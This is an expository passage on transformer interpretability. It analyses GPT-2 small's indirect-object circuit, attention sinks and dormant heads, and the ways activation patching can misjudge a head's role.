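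Wang and colleagues proposed that the four heads send two signals. A token signal steers the name movers away from "John" wherever the name appears. A position signal steers them away from the place where the repeated name first appeared, whichever name is there. Both signals favor "Mary" in the original sentence. To separate them, the researchers needed a case in which they favor different names. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still "John", but it first appears in the first name slot. If the four heads' outputs from this prompt are patched into the original run, the token signal still works against "John", but the position signal now works against the first name slot, which holds "Mary" in the original sentence.

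Six combinations are possible, because the position can match the original or be reversed, and the repeated name can be the original one, an unrelated one or the other name. For each combination, the researchers patched the outputs of all four heads together and let everything later recompute. The average logit differences closely follow a simple sum:

$$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

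$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the repeated name first appears in the same slot as in the original and −1 if it first appears in the other slot. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 if the repeated name is "John", 0 if it is an unrelated name, and −1 if it is "Mary". The first column gives an example of the prompt that supplied the four heads' outputs.

| Prompt supplying the outputs | $S_{\text{pos}}$ | $S_{\text{tok}}$ | Fitted | Measured |
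|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (the original) | 1 | 1 | 3.30 | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | 1 | 0 | 2.31 | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | 1 | −1 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | −1 | 1 | −1.32 | −0.99 |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | −1 | 0 | −2.31 | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | −1 | −1 | −3.30 | −3.16 |

Position is the stronger signal. Reversing it gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary" in all three cases, while reversing only the token signal leaves "Mary" ahead by 1.77. The two effects are also nearly additive, since reversing the position lowers the logit difference by 4.41 to 4.93, whatever the repeated name is.

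All six measured values are higher than the fitted ones, by an average of 0.28. With the position reversed and the token intact, for example, the fit predicts −1.32 and the measured value is −0.99. Adding a constant of 0.28 to the formula reduces the average error to 0.10 without changing either coefficient. The constant may reflect a slight preference for "Mary" that doesn't depend on these four heads.

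All six prompts have a repeated name at the same position in the second clause, so the S-inhibition heads presumably attend to that position in every case. If so, their attention patterns would look much the same whether the patched signal made the model choose "Mary" or "John", and the difference would be in what the heads read there.

The exact content of the position signal remains uncertain. When Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from sentences with longer openings, the logit difference only went from 3.56 to 3.57. The signal therefore doesn't depend on the name's absolute position in the text. The researchers expect it to encode the distance between the two mentions of "John". However, the longer openings preserved both this distance and the order of the names, so a signal meaning "the second name" would have passed the same test.

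Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, treated the signal as a choice between the first and second name and found that a single direction in the residual stream carries most of it. They worked at the final position after layer 8, which is after all the S-inhibition heads and before any name movers. They calculated which direction there would most strongly shift the name movers' attention scores from one name to the other, then replaced only the stream's component along that direction with its value from a prompt in which the first two names were swapped.

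The logit difference fell by an average of 111.5%, where 100% would bring it to zero, and the model chose the wrong name in 45.1% of cases. Replacing all 768 dimensions at that point raised these figures only slightly, to 123.6% and 54.8%. The corresponding patch in the table, with the position reversed and the token intact, lowered the difference from 3.55 to −0.99, or by 128%. The prompts and the averaging differ, so the comparison is rough, but the agreement suggests that the experiments measured the same signal.

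Makelov and colleagues also searched for a direction by optimizing its effect on the output, without using attention scores. In the residual stream, this found a direction with an even larger effect, 140.7%. In the MLP of layer 8, it found one with an effect of 46.7%, even though replacing that MLP's whole activation did not lower the logit difference. A large patching effect along an optimized direction is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction. The direction derived from the attention scores is more convincing because it comes from the known mechanism that determines where the name movers attend.

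A more recent experiment suggests that the four heads are not equally important. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs at the final position could switch the model's answer. They replaced these outputs with those from a prompt that repeats the other name, as in the last row of the table, and counted a success if the model then preferred that prompt's answer. Replacing the outputs of 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together succeeded on 90.5% of 2,048 pairs of prompts. No single head succeeded on more than 7.2%, and no two heads together on more than 46.6%.

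The missing head, 7.3, was also the weakest in the original study. When Wang and colleagues removed all four S-inhibition heads from the circuit, the logit difference was 0.24. Putting back 7.3 alone raised it to 0.43, while putting back any one of the others raised it to between 0.86 and 1.01. This difference isn't visible in the attention patterns used to group these heads into one class.

The smallest set of heads whose replacement switches the answer contains no name movers, although name movers write the answer. This is probably because several heads copy names, so an intervention has to replace many of them at once. The three S-inhibition heads come before all the name movers and can redirect the whole group.

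### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but write information about where the first one was, so an earlier head must have brought that information to the second "John". Path patching confirmed that the S-inhibition heads depend mainly on their values, and identified four heads that affect those values (0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9). These four heads fall into two pairs based on their attention patterns.

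Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues called them duplicate-token heads and checked their behavior outside the task. They gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, and measured how much attention each token in the copy paid to its earlier occurrence. Both heads were among the top three. The attention pattern is a good guide here, because a head that attends from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence probably has something to do with repetition. But the pattern doesn't show whether the head retrieves the word or its location.

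The other two heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". This is typical of induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. When "John" appears again after "John went", such a head makes the model more likely to predict "went" next. On the random sequences, both heads ranked among the five with the most attention of this kind and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token.

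Heads 5.5 and 6.9 therefore appear from the attention plot to promote "went", and in ordinary text they might, but that wouldn't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John". To find out how the heads affect this choice, Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads together, using the same kinds of prompts that had separated the two signals. Reversing the position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position reduced it by less than 8% as much.

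The two groups of heads thus supply the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The induction heads act as pointers, because where they attend depends on where the first "John" was. The S-inhibition heads can get the token signal without either group, because they attend to the second "John", where the name is already available.

Wang and colleagues didn't check whether the duplicate-token heads' OV matrices copy positional information, and they didn't work out how the induction heads convert their attention into a position signal. The patching experiments show that the information passes through these heads, but not how the heads encode it.

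An induction head at the second "John" can find "went" only if the key at "went" records that the previous word was "John". The researchers patched paths into the induction heads' keys at that position and found that two heads, 2.2 and 4.11, had a clear effect. Both attend mainly to the previous token, and on the random sequences they had the two highest previous-token scores of all 144 heads. Those scores alone would have identified the same two heads, but not shown that this task uses them.

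### Heads with faint patterns

The attention patterns were much less helpful for three other heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. Wang and colleagues found them by patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' keys at the second "John", which help determine how strongly those heads attend there. All three had a positive effect. They called the three heads "fuzzy" because their patterns only loosely resemble those of the duplicate-token and induction heads.

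Head 5.8 attends from the second "John" to "went" more than to any other token except the first in the sentence, but the weight is less than 0.1, so it is easy to miss in the plots. Head 5.9 attends to "went" but also to tokens before the first "John". Head 0.10 attends from the second "John" to the first, with noticeable attention to the tokens in between.

A faint attention pattern did not reliably mean that a head was unimportant. With all three duplicate-token heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was 0.60. Restoring only head 0.1 raised it to 1.90, restoring only the fuzzy 0.10 raised it to 1.66, and restoring only 3.0 raised it to 1.05. By this test, 0.10 mattered more than 3.0, whose pattern is much clearer. The two fuzzy induction heads had smaller effects. In a circuit without the negative name movers, removing 5.8 lowered the logit difference from 4.07 to 3.83, and removing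 5.9 lowered it to 3.33.

The test on random sequences would also have missed head 0.10, which did not stand out on them. In ordinary web text, this head mostly attends from a token to itself, but when the token is a name that has appeared before, the head attends to the earlier occurrence. A test with random tokens can't detect a head that responds specifically to repeated names.

The attention patterns of the clearer duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, also don't show how these heads affect the answer. Each head's output at the second "John" helps the model choose "Mary" through the S-inhibition heads' values, but the same output has the opposite effect through their keys.

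### How much the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit performs the task as well as the full model, a property they call faithfulness. They mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit, along with the circuit's own heads at positions where they have no role, and left the MLPs running. The remaining model had a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which they report as 87% of its performance.

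A high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation. The researchers also tried a smaller circuit with 13 heads, leaving out the negative and backup name movers and the three fuzzy heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it scored better than the larger circuit, which had twice as many heads. Heads that push in opposite directions can cancel, so leaving out both kinds may bring the total closer to the full model's while making the explanation less accurate.

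For this reason the researchers added a test of completeness. It removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares the two logit differences. If the circuit includes everything that matters, the two should stay close whichever heads are removed. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but the full model kept working much better than the smaller circuit after such removals.

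The larger circuit failed when the researchers searched for difficult sets of heads to remove. The search started with an empty set and added one head at a time, each time choosing from a random sample the head whose removal changed the circuit's score most. Some sets produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't explain why these combinations caused such large gaps. Both circuits did about equally badly on this test.

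The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Removing the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference. Removing any one of the others had little effect, but removing all of them together brought the difference to −1.1. The 26 heads explain much of how information moves between positions, but the model also depends on processing within each position, which the circuit doesn't describe.

Wang and colleagues correctly predicted a weakness in the model from the circuit. If the model picks out "John" because the name repeats, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. They tested this by splitting the prompt into two sentences and inserting a short one between them, such as "Mary had a good day". The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead,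 the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. When "Mary" was repeated, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

### The same task in other models

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family. Again only a few heads directly affected the answer, but some of them didn't attend to the two names, and the researchers suspected more complex behavior. Merullo and colleagues later did the full analysis and found all the same classes of heads. Their S-inhibition heads were 12.3, 13.4 and a third head that their paper gives as 13.13 in some places and 13.14 in others.

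The main difference was in the negative name movers. GPT-2 medium has one important head of this kind, 19.1, which lowers the logit of whatever name it attends to, as its counterparts in GPT-2 small do. But it attends to the second mention of the repeated name, so it lowers the wrong answer's logit and helps the model answer correctly. Its direct effect on the logit difference was the largest of any head. The earlier heads that its queries depend on are mostly different from those that influence the ordinary name movers.

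A head's effect on the answer depends on both where it attends and what its OV circuit does. A negative OV circuit harms the answer in GPT-2 small, where the head attends to the right name, but improves it in GPT-2 medium, where the head attends to the wrong name. An analyst who assumed that every head with a negative copy score works against the task would have misread the most important head in GPT-2 medium.

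Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect-object sentences. The average logit difference rose to 11.56 after three passes through the data and to 26.83 after 100. The training mostly strengthened the existing circuit. Name mover 9.9 attended less to "John", and backup head 10.10 began to behave like a regular name mover, as its contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

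The negative name movers also grew stronger, even after long training on the one task where they seem to do harm. Chhabra and colleagues connect this with research on copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a token the model was already about to copy. They also patched the trained model's attention patterns into the original model on the same sentences. This improved the performance of the original circuit's heads with their OV matrices unchanged, so part of the improvement from training came from changes in where the heads attend.

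Even models with the same architecture can depend on different numbers of heads. He and colleagues repeated their search on five other models built like GPT-2 small, which differed from one another only in the random seed used for training. Their accuracy ranged from 98.9% to 99.8%, compared with 99.6% for GPT-2 small. In each of the five, swapping one particular pair of heads switched the answer in more than 90% of cases, and no other pair did, whereas GPT-2 small needed three heads. Every pair had one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10, which would fit a steering head and a name mover. However, the test measures only whether a set of heads is sufficient, not what each head does.

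The same researchers tested seven newer models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. Each model has between 336 and 1,280 heads, and in every one they found a set of at most seven that switched the answer more than 90% of the time. This is evidence that larger models also pass the choice of name through a few heads at the final position. The test did not examine the earlier steps, such as detecting the repeated name.

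A model trained only for this task can manage with far less. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced each sentence to three names and two marker tokens. With six possible names there are only 60 such sequences, and the model saw all of them in training, so its perfect accuracy doesn't show that it could handle new ones. It had one layer, two heads and no MLPs. At the final marker, the first head attended to both names in the opening pair and wrote roughly their sum. The second wrote roughly the right name minus the wrong one. Adding the two outputs cancels the wrong name:

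$$(\text{right} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{right} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{right}$$

Adhikari describes the second head as attending to the repeated name's second mention and, in the opening pair, to the name that doesn't repeat. The averaged attention plots do look like this, but the head can't be selecting the right name in the way they suggest. Compare "John Mary Mary" with "John Mary John". The model has only one layer, so the query at the final marker is the same in both, and so are the keys at the first two names. If their scores are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the ratio of their attention weights is

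$$\frac{A_1}{A_2} = e^{s_1 - s_2}$$

in both sequences. Changing the third name changes the softmax total, which raises or lowers both weights together. The apparent preference for the right name can arise only from averaging over many pairs of names. In GPT-2 small, the ratio itself can change, because the S-inhibition heads alter the name movers' queries before the name movers attend.

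## Heads that attend strongly and write almost nothing

In the indirect-object circuit, head 5.8 attends more to the first token of the sentence than to "went", the word that matters for its role. Many heads in language models similarly send a large share of their attention, from nearly every position, to one token that has little to do with the surrounding text. Such a token is called an attention sink, and it appears as a bright vertical stripe in an attention plot. The stripe does not by itself show that the token is important or that the head is idle.

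### Why attention has to go somewhere

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to read still adds a weighted average of its sources' values to the residual stream. It can avoid doing damage by giving nearly all its attention to a source whose value is close to zero, and so writing almost nothing. Researchers call this a no-op, after the computer instruction that has no effect.

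A sink with a value of exactly zero works like a volume control. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, rewrite the head's output as

$$o = (1 - A_s)\sum_{j \ne s} \frac{A_j}{1 - A_s}\, w_j$$

where $A_s$ is the weight on the sink and $w_j$ is the vector the head writes from token $j$. The sum is what the head would write if the sink were absent, and the factor in front scales it. With 90% of its attention on the sink, the head writes at a tenth of full strength. Blocking attention to the sink removes this factor, which is why knocking out the edge to "When" made the invented head's contribution so much larger.

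To test whether the first token's value matters, Fu and colleagues set it to zero in every head of two language models, and performance barely fell. When they did this only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average, performance was about the same or slightly better.

Some newer models build a sink into the softmax itself. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models add a learned term to the softmax denominator, with no value vector, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. This doesn't always remove the ordinary sink. Fu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4 has such a term but still gives the first token substantial attention.

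Models also differ in how they produce the sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the first-token sink to three interacting parts: a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP layer's effect on the position encoding, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. But for each part, some other models lack it and still have sinks, so the explanation for GPT-2 may not apply to other models.

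### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that sinks are unavoidable on at least one task, so they are not always an accident that better training would prevent. In this task, each sequence starts with a marker, and the later tokens are all ordinary except for one trigger. Three coordinates of each token's vector show its type. The others hold random content, except in the marker, which has none. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, excluding the marker. At every other position, it must output zero.

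The main theorem covers a single softmax attention head with no MLP. It assumes that the content coordinates are independent draws from a continuous distribution with bounded density, and it defines the model's error as its largest error on any input. For any small $\varepsilon$, if this error is low enough, then with high probability the head gives the start marker at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of its attention at every non-trigger position. How low the error must be depends on $\varepsilon$, the required probability, the sequence length, the number of dimensions and the content distribution.

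The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a nearly perfect model often gives ordinary tokens a fixed share of its attention at positions where it should output zero. Short sequences show that large values can't always cancel, so the values of many ordinary tokens must be close to zero. Two of these tokens, $z$ and $z'$, differ clearly in one content coordinate. When each is placed between the start marker and the same trigger, the correct outputs at the trigger differ by $(z - z')/2$. But the head writes almost nothing from either token or from the marker, so its two outputs can differ only along the trigger's own value vector. Ran-Milo chooses the coordinate so that the required difference doesn't lie along that vector, so the model must get at least one of the two sequences wrong.

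The guarantee is weaker for models with several layers. When the trigger is in the third position or later, at least one layer must have a sink for at least one non-trigger position, but the theorem doesn't identify which layer. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, one head gave the start marker almost no attention while others had strong sinks.

Ran-Milo also proved that a head can solve the task perfectly with no attention on the start marker if it uses ReLU instead of softmax. ReLU turns negative scores into zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, so the need for a sink comes from softmax's requirement that they do. The task is modeled on real heads, such as one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, but the theorem doesn't show that every sink in a language model exists for this reason.

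### How small the sink's value must be

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, derived a bound that makes the no-op explanation easy to check. Suppose a head gives a sink $s$ at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of its attention, its output has length at most $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V_{\max}$. Here the values are measured in the same space as the output. The other tokens share at most $\varepsilon$ of the attention, so together they contribute a vector no longer than $\varepsilon V_{\max}$. The sink's own contribution, which has length at least $(1 - \varepsilon)\lVert v_s \rVert$, can't be longer than the output and that remainder combined. Therefore

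$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $V_{\max} = 5$, the sink's value can have a length of at most $(0.1 + 0.25)/0.95$, or about 0.37, which is about 7% of the longest value's length. If an analyst measures a length of 3, the head can't be doing a no-op at those positions, whatever its attention pattern.

The bound quickly gets weaker as attention spreads out. With 80% of attention on the sink, the sink value can have a length of at most 1.4. With 50%, the limit is 5.2, which is more than $V_{\max}$ and so adds no constraint, because the other tokens' values could cancel a full-sized sink value.

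A tiny sink value doesn't guarantee a tiny output either. If $v_s$ is zero, the output can still have length up to $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, which is 0.25 in this example. This remaining output can matter a great deal, as it did for the invented head that attended mostly to "When".

### Dormant heads in language models

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) showed that a head can be idle on one kind of text and important on another. Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B attended mostly to the first token in Wikipedia articles but spread its attention over other tokens in code. Setting the head's output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but had little effect on how well it predicted Wikipedia text. An analyst who tested only Wikipedia text would have concluded that the head did nothing.

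Guo and colleagues also proposed an explanation of how sinks form during training. When one token has a small value, attending to it does the least harm, so training increases the attention it gets. Once most positions attend to it, its value adds an unwanted vector at all of them, so training shrinks the value further. They proved parts of this for a simplified one-layer model and saw the same trend in checkpoints from OLMo-7B's training. In layer 24, average attention to the sink tokens rose above 90%, while their values shrank far below those of other tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers have confirmed small sink values in BERT, vision transformers, LLaMA and OLMo. It lists two problems as still largely open: how attention and values reinforce each other in training, and what mechanism shrinks the values.

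More recently, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted inactive heads across whole models. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, they compared 12 ways of scoring inactivity in 14 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They set the outputs of the heads that a score marked as inactive to zero, choosing the heads separately for each input, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Zero is a reasonable replacement here because they were testing whether these heads already write almost nothing.

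Scoring heads by their average attention to the first token made it possible to remove 4.6% of them on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Using the best of the other scores for each model raised this to 12.2%. Choosing the best score separately for each model favors the second figure, but that is unlikely to explain the largest gaps, such as 1.5% versus 19.5% in the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2 7B. The most reliable score was the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, which ranked first in 8 models and in the top three in 13.

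First-token attention is a poor way to identify inactive heads, partly because the first token isn't always the main sink. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that OLMo-2 uses two sink tokens and that Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token. The score also depends heavily on the input. To mark 15% of the heads in OLMo-2 as inactive, they needed a threshold of 7.7% average attention to the first token on MMLU but 26.5% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Most of the marked heads were in late layers on MMLU, while many were in early layers on PIQA. When they scored heads by the length of their output vectors instead, the thresholds were similar on both datasets, and so were the layers of the marked heads.

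These removals show that the model can answer multiple-choice questions without the heads, but the researchers didn't test other text or long answers. Fu and colleagues averaged the factor $1 - A_s$ over many tokens and found that the same few heads in a layer were the most active across datasets, which suggests that some heads are idle almost everywhere. But a head that responds only to apostrophes would also have a low average. A head that isn't dormant can also appear idle because of how an experiment removes it.

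### When the sink sends something

A sink can also have a value vector of ordinary length. Every position that attends to the sink then receives roughly the same vector. Fesser and colleagues call this a broadcast. Its attention plot shows the same vertical stripe as that of a no-op.

They trained small models on one task for each mechanism. In the no-op task, the head had to output zero for random vectors on one side of a fixed boundary and reproduce the others. It learned to attend from the first group to a sink with a value close to zero. The causal tests used a variant in which some positions had to keep their vector unchanged, so the head should add nothing. Other positions had to end at zero, so the head had to cancel the vector already there. Every sequence included the same extra token, which the head could use as a sink. Positions where the head should add nothing gave this token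 99.3% of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2%. The vector written from it had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens.

In the broadcast task, a two-layer model receives 32 random vectors and must add a rotated copy of one of them, the source, to every position. The source is chosen by its content, so its position changes from sequence to sequence. In the model used for the causal tests, both layers gave the source more than 90% of their attention. The table shows the mean squared error after different changes at the sink.

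| Change at the sink | No-op task | Broadcast task, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 3.073 |
| Ordinary value from another sequence | 0.500 | 2.013 |
| Attention to the sink removed | 0.144 | 2.269 |

Setting the sink's value to zero separates the two cases most clearly. Removing attention to the sink disrupts both, because in the no-op task the head then has to attend to tokens with ordinary values. Damage to the output after an attention knockout is therefore not evidence that the sink carries information.

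Swapping in the source value from a different sequence tests the broadcast more precisely. In the second layer, this swap moved the model's output close to what the other sequence's source required, and the error against that new target fell from 1.914 to 0.230. Swapping in an ordinary value from the other sequence changed the output by a similar amount but raised this error to 2.123. In the first layer, swapping the source values lowered the error only to 1.868, although attention to the source looked much the same as in the second layer. Setting the source's value to zero in the first layer still did great damage, so the layer was important for something other than carrying the final content.

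Fesser and colleagues use two measurements to tell the mechanisms apart. One is the length of the sink's value divided by the average length for other tokens. The other is the stable rank of the head's update. To calculate it, stack the vectors written at all positions into a matrix $U$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and take

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

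The stable rank is 1 when every position receives a multiple of the same vector, and higher when the update spreads over several directions. A sink that has a value vector of ordinary length and receives nearly all the attention will almost always produce a stable rank close to 1. The length of the value vector is therefore the main way to tell the two mechanisms apart, and the stable rank is mainly useful for confirming that other tokens add little.

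### What vision models show

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In DINOv2-Giant, a large vision transformer, the sinks fell into two groups. Most sinks in early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the average length, as a no-op requires. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length, and their updates had a stable rank near 1.

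Fesser and colleagues then changed the sinks' values and attention in pretrained vision transformers and measured how much the final patch vectors moved. For sinks with small values, setting the value to zero or using a sink value from another image had little effect, while inserting an ordinary value or removing attention had a much larger effect. For the broadcast group, setting the value to zero changed the final vectors substantially, but replacing it with the sink's value from another image had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. These sinks therefore contribute largely the same thing for every image, more like a learned constant than a summary of the picture. Only the toy task gives clear causal support for the stronger form of broadcast, in which the sink distributes information about the particular input.

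The researchers also trained a vision model whose heads could reduce their output directly through a gate. No-op sinks fell from 0.25 to zero per image, as expected if the gate replaces them, while broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. These counts include any head in which at least 90% of positions give the same token at least half their attention. Under a stricter rule that includes every position, the original model had almost no no-op sinks, so the drop in no-op sinks depends on the definition. The rise in broadcast sinks appears under both rules.

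Fesser and colleagues ran none of these tests on a language model, so the finding that both types of sink coexist in a pretrained model, and the causal differences between them, apply only to vision models so far. The closest result elsewhere comes from *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which examines language models that also process inputs such as sound and images. It treats the sinks' contribution as a shared bias added to all tokens, but presents only as a hypothesis the idea that this bias has a useful structure.

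We should also expect a difference because any patch in a vision transformer can collect information from the whole image before sending it out, while the first token in a language model such as GPT-2 can't receive anything from later tokens. If every prompt begins with the same token, that token can only send the same value each time. Later sinks don't have this limit. Punctuation marks, for example, often attract attention and, as Fu and colleagues point out, often gather information from the words before them.

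### Weighting attention by length

The first correction to an attention plot is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector the head writes. This is the norm-weighted attention that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed:

$$\lVert A_{ij}\,W_{OV}x_j \rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert W_{OV}x_j \rVert$$

In BERT, many heads attend strongly to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Earlier researchers had found that changing this attention hardly affected the model's predictions, and suggested that it was a no-op. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's norm-weighted score was small. Across heads and positions, its attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so its vectors tended to be shorter where attention was higher. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, even though they received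 about as much attention. An unweighted plot therefore exaggerates the influence of both common words and sinks.

The correction doesn't account for the vector's direction. Each head in GPT-2 small forms its query from 64 combinations of the 768 numbers in the residual stream, and any part of a vector outside those combinations doesn't affect that query. Similarly, a long vector at right angles to the Mary-minus-John direction adds nothing directly to the logit difference. It could still affect another head or matter on other text, so it is more useful to check whether any component involved in the task reads it.

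If a head broadcasts a vector, adding exactly the same one at every position, it changes all the keys of a later head by the same amount. This shifts all of a query's scores equally, and softmax cancels the shift. If we ignore layer normalisation and position encodings that act inside the attention scores, the shared vector can change where the later head attends only through the queries, however large the vector is.

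Norm-weighted attention is also computed separately for each head. A layer adds up its heads' outputs before they enter the residual stream, so two heads can write long vectors that cancel, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note. Both heads would look active, although together they have no effect. A short vector can have a large effect if later components are sensitive to its direction, so a low score doesn't prove that a token has no effect.

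### Checking a strongly attended token

The cheapest checks come first, and each one narrows down what the next has to test.

1. Multiply the token's attention weight by the length of the vector the head writes from it. Compare the result with the scores of the other tokens, and check whether the model has a hidden sink term in its softmax.
2. If the score is low, compare the length of the head's whole output with that of other heads in the layer. A short output suggests a no-op. A long one means that the head is getting its effect from tokens with less attention.
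3. Before calling the head dormant, run it on other kinds of text, such as code, and look for positions where the stripe disappears.
4. If the score is high, compare what the head writes at different positions and on different prompts. A vector that is the same at every position suggests a broadcast, and one that is also the same on every prompt is a constant.
5. Project the vector onto a direction that matters for the task, such as the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors, and onto the directions that later heads in the circuit read.
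6. Keep the attention pattern fixed and set the token's value to zero, then try an ordinary token's value instead. If only the ordinary value changes the answer, the token is acting as a no-op sink. If zero changes it too, use the same token's value from another prompt to find out whether the content varies. This last swap can't reveal anything about a first token that is identical in both prompts.

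## When patching misses a working head or credits an idle one

A working head may write a long vector in a relevant direction and still show no effect when an analyst patches it. Both prompts may contain the information it writes, the metric may cancel its effect, or other heads may make up for the loss. If the analyst estimated the effect from gradients instead of running the patch, the estimate may be wrong.

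### Content that both prompts share

Every indirect-object prompt ends where a name should come next, and so does the altered version with three unrelated names. If a head signals that a name comes next, patching between these prompts won't remove that signal, and neither will mean ablation over them.

Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit of every name and another 1 to "Mary". Patching in its output from a prompt with unrelated names removes only the 1. Even if the patch removed the 4, the logit difference between two names would not reflect it, so the analyst has to change both the prompt and the metric. The new prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John bought a very large", where an object should come next. The metric could be the average logit of common names minus the average logit of common objects. The new prompt differs from the original in many ways, so a large effect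 shows only that the head is worth a closer look.

### Effects that cancel in the metric

Heads 10.2 and 11.9 in GPT-2 small attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and raise the logits of both names. Suppose such a head gives each name 0.4 of its attention and would add 10 to a name's logit at full attention. It then adds 4 to each name's logit, which leaves the logit difference unchanged. Removing the head would still make both names less likely relative to words such as "the".

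The attention pattern is the better guide to what this head does. The null result correctly shows only that the head doesn't help the model choose between the names. Recording the two logits separately, after subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary, shows the rest of its effect. Another check is to set the head's attention to "John" to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the other weights. In this example, that raises the logit difference by 4, which reveals the two opposing contributions.

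### Backup name movers

The three main name movers have large direct effects on the answer, but when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Later heads could respond to the knockout, which they cannot do in path patching.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching in the damaged model. They selected eight heads that belonged to no other group and had a direct effect above 2%, and called them backup name movers. Before the knockout, these heads behaved in several ways:

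| Heads | Attend mainly to | Write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | "Mary", like the name movers | The name they attend to |
| 10.2, 11.9 | "Mary" and the first "John" equally | Both names |
| 11.2 | The first "John" | Mostly "John" |
| 9.7 | The second "John" | Unclear |

Head 9.7 copies "John" according to the paper's main text, but the appendix describes it as writing negatively. These two behaviors would have opposite effects on the answer.

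Attention is a better guide than patching for the first four heads. Their attention patterns and outputs in the intact model already suggest that they copy names, but removing any one of them would probably change the answer very little. The negative name movers also contributed to the repair by opposing the right name less after the knockout, and head 10.7 even began to favor it.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with their own prompts and found a somewhat larger drop in logit difference, from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. The combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this increase mattered, they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The backups' contribution had risen by 1.11, so other components presumably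 made up for part of the loss when the backups couldn't respond.

### Why models repair themselves

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing the change in a logit with the change in the ablated head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

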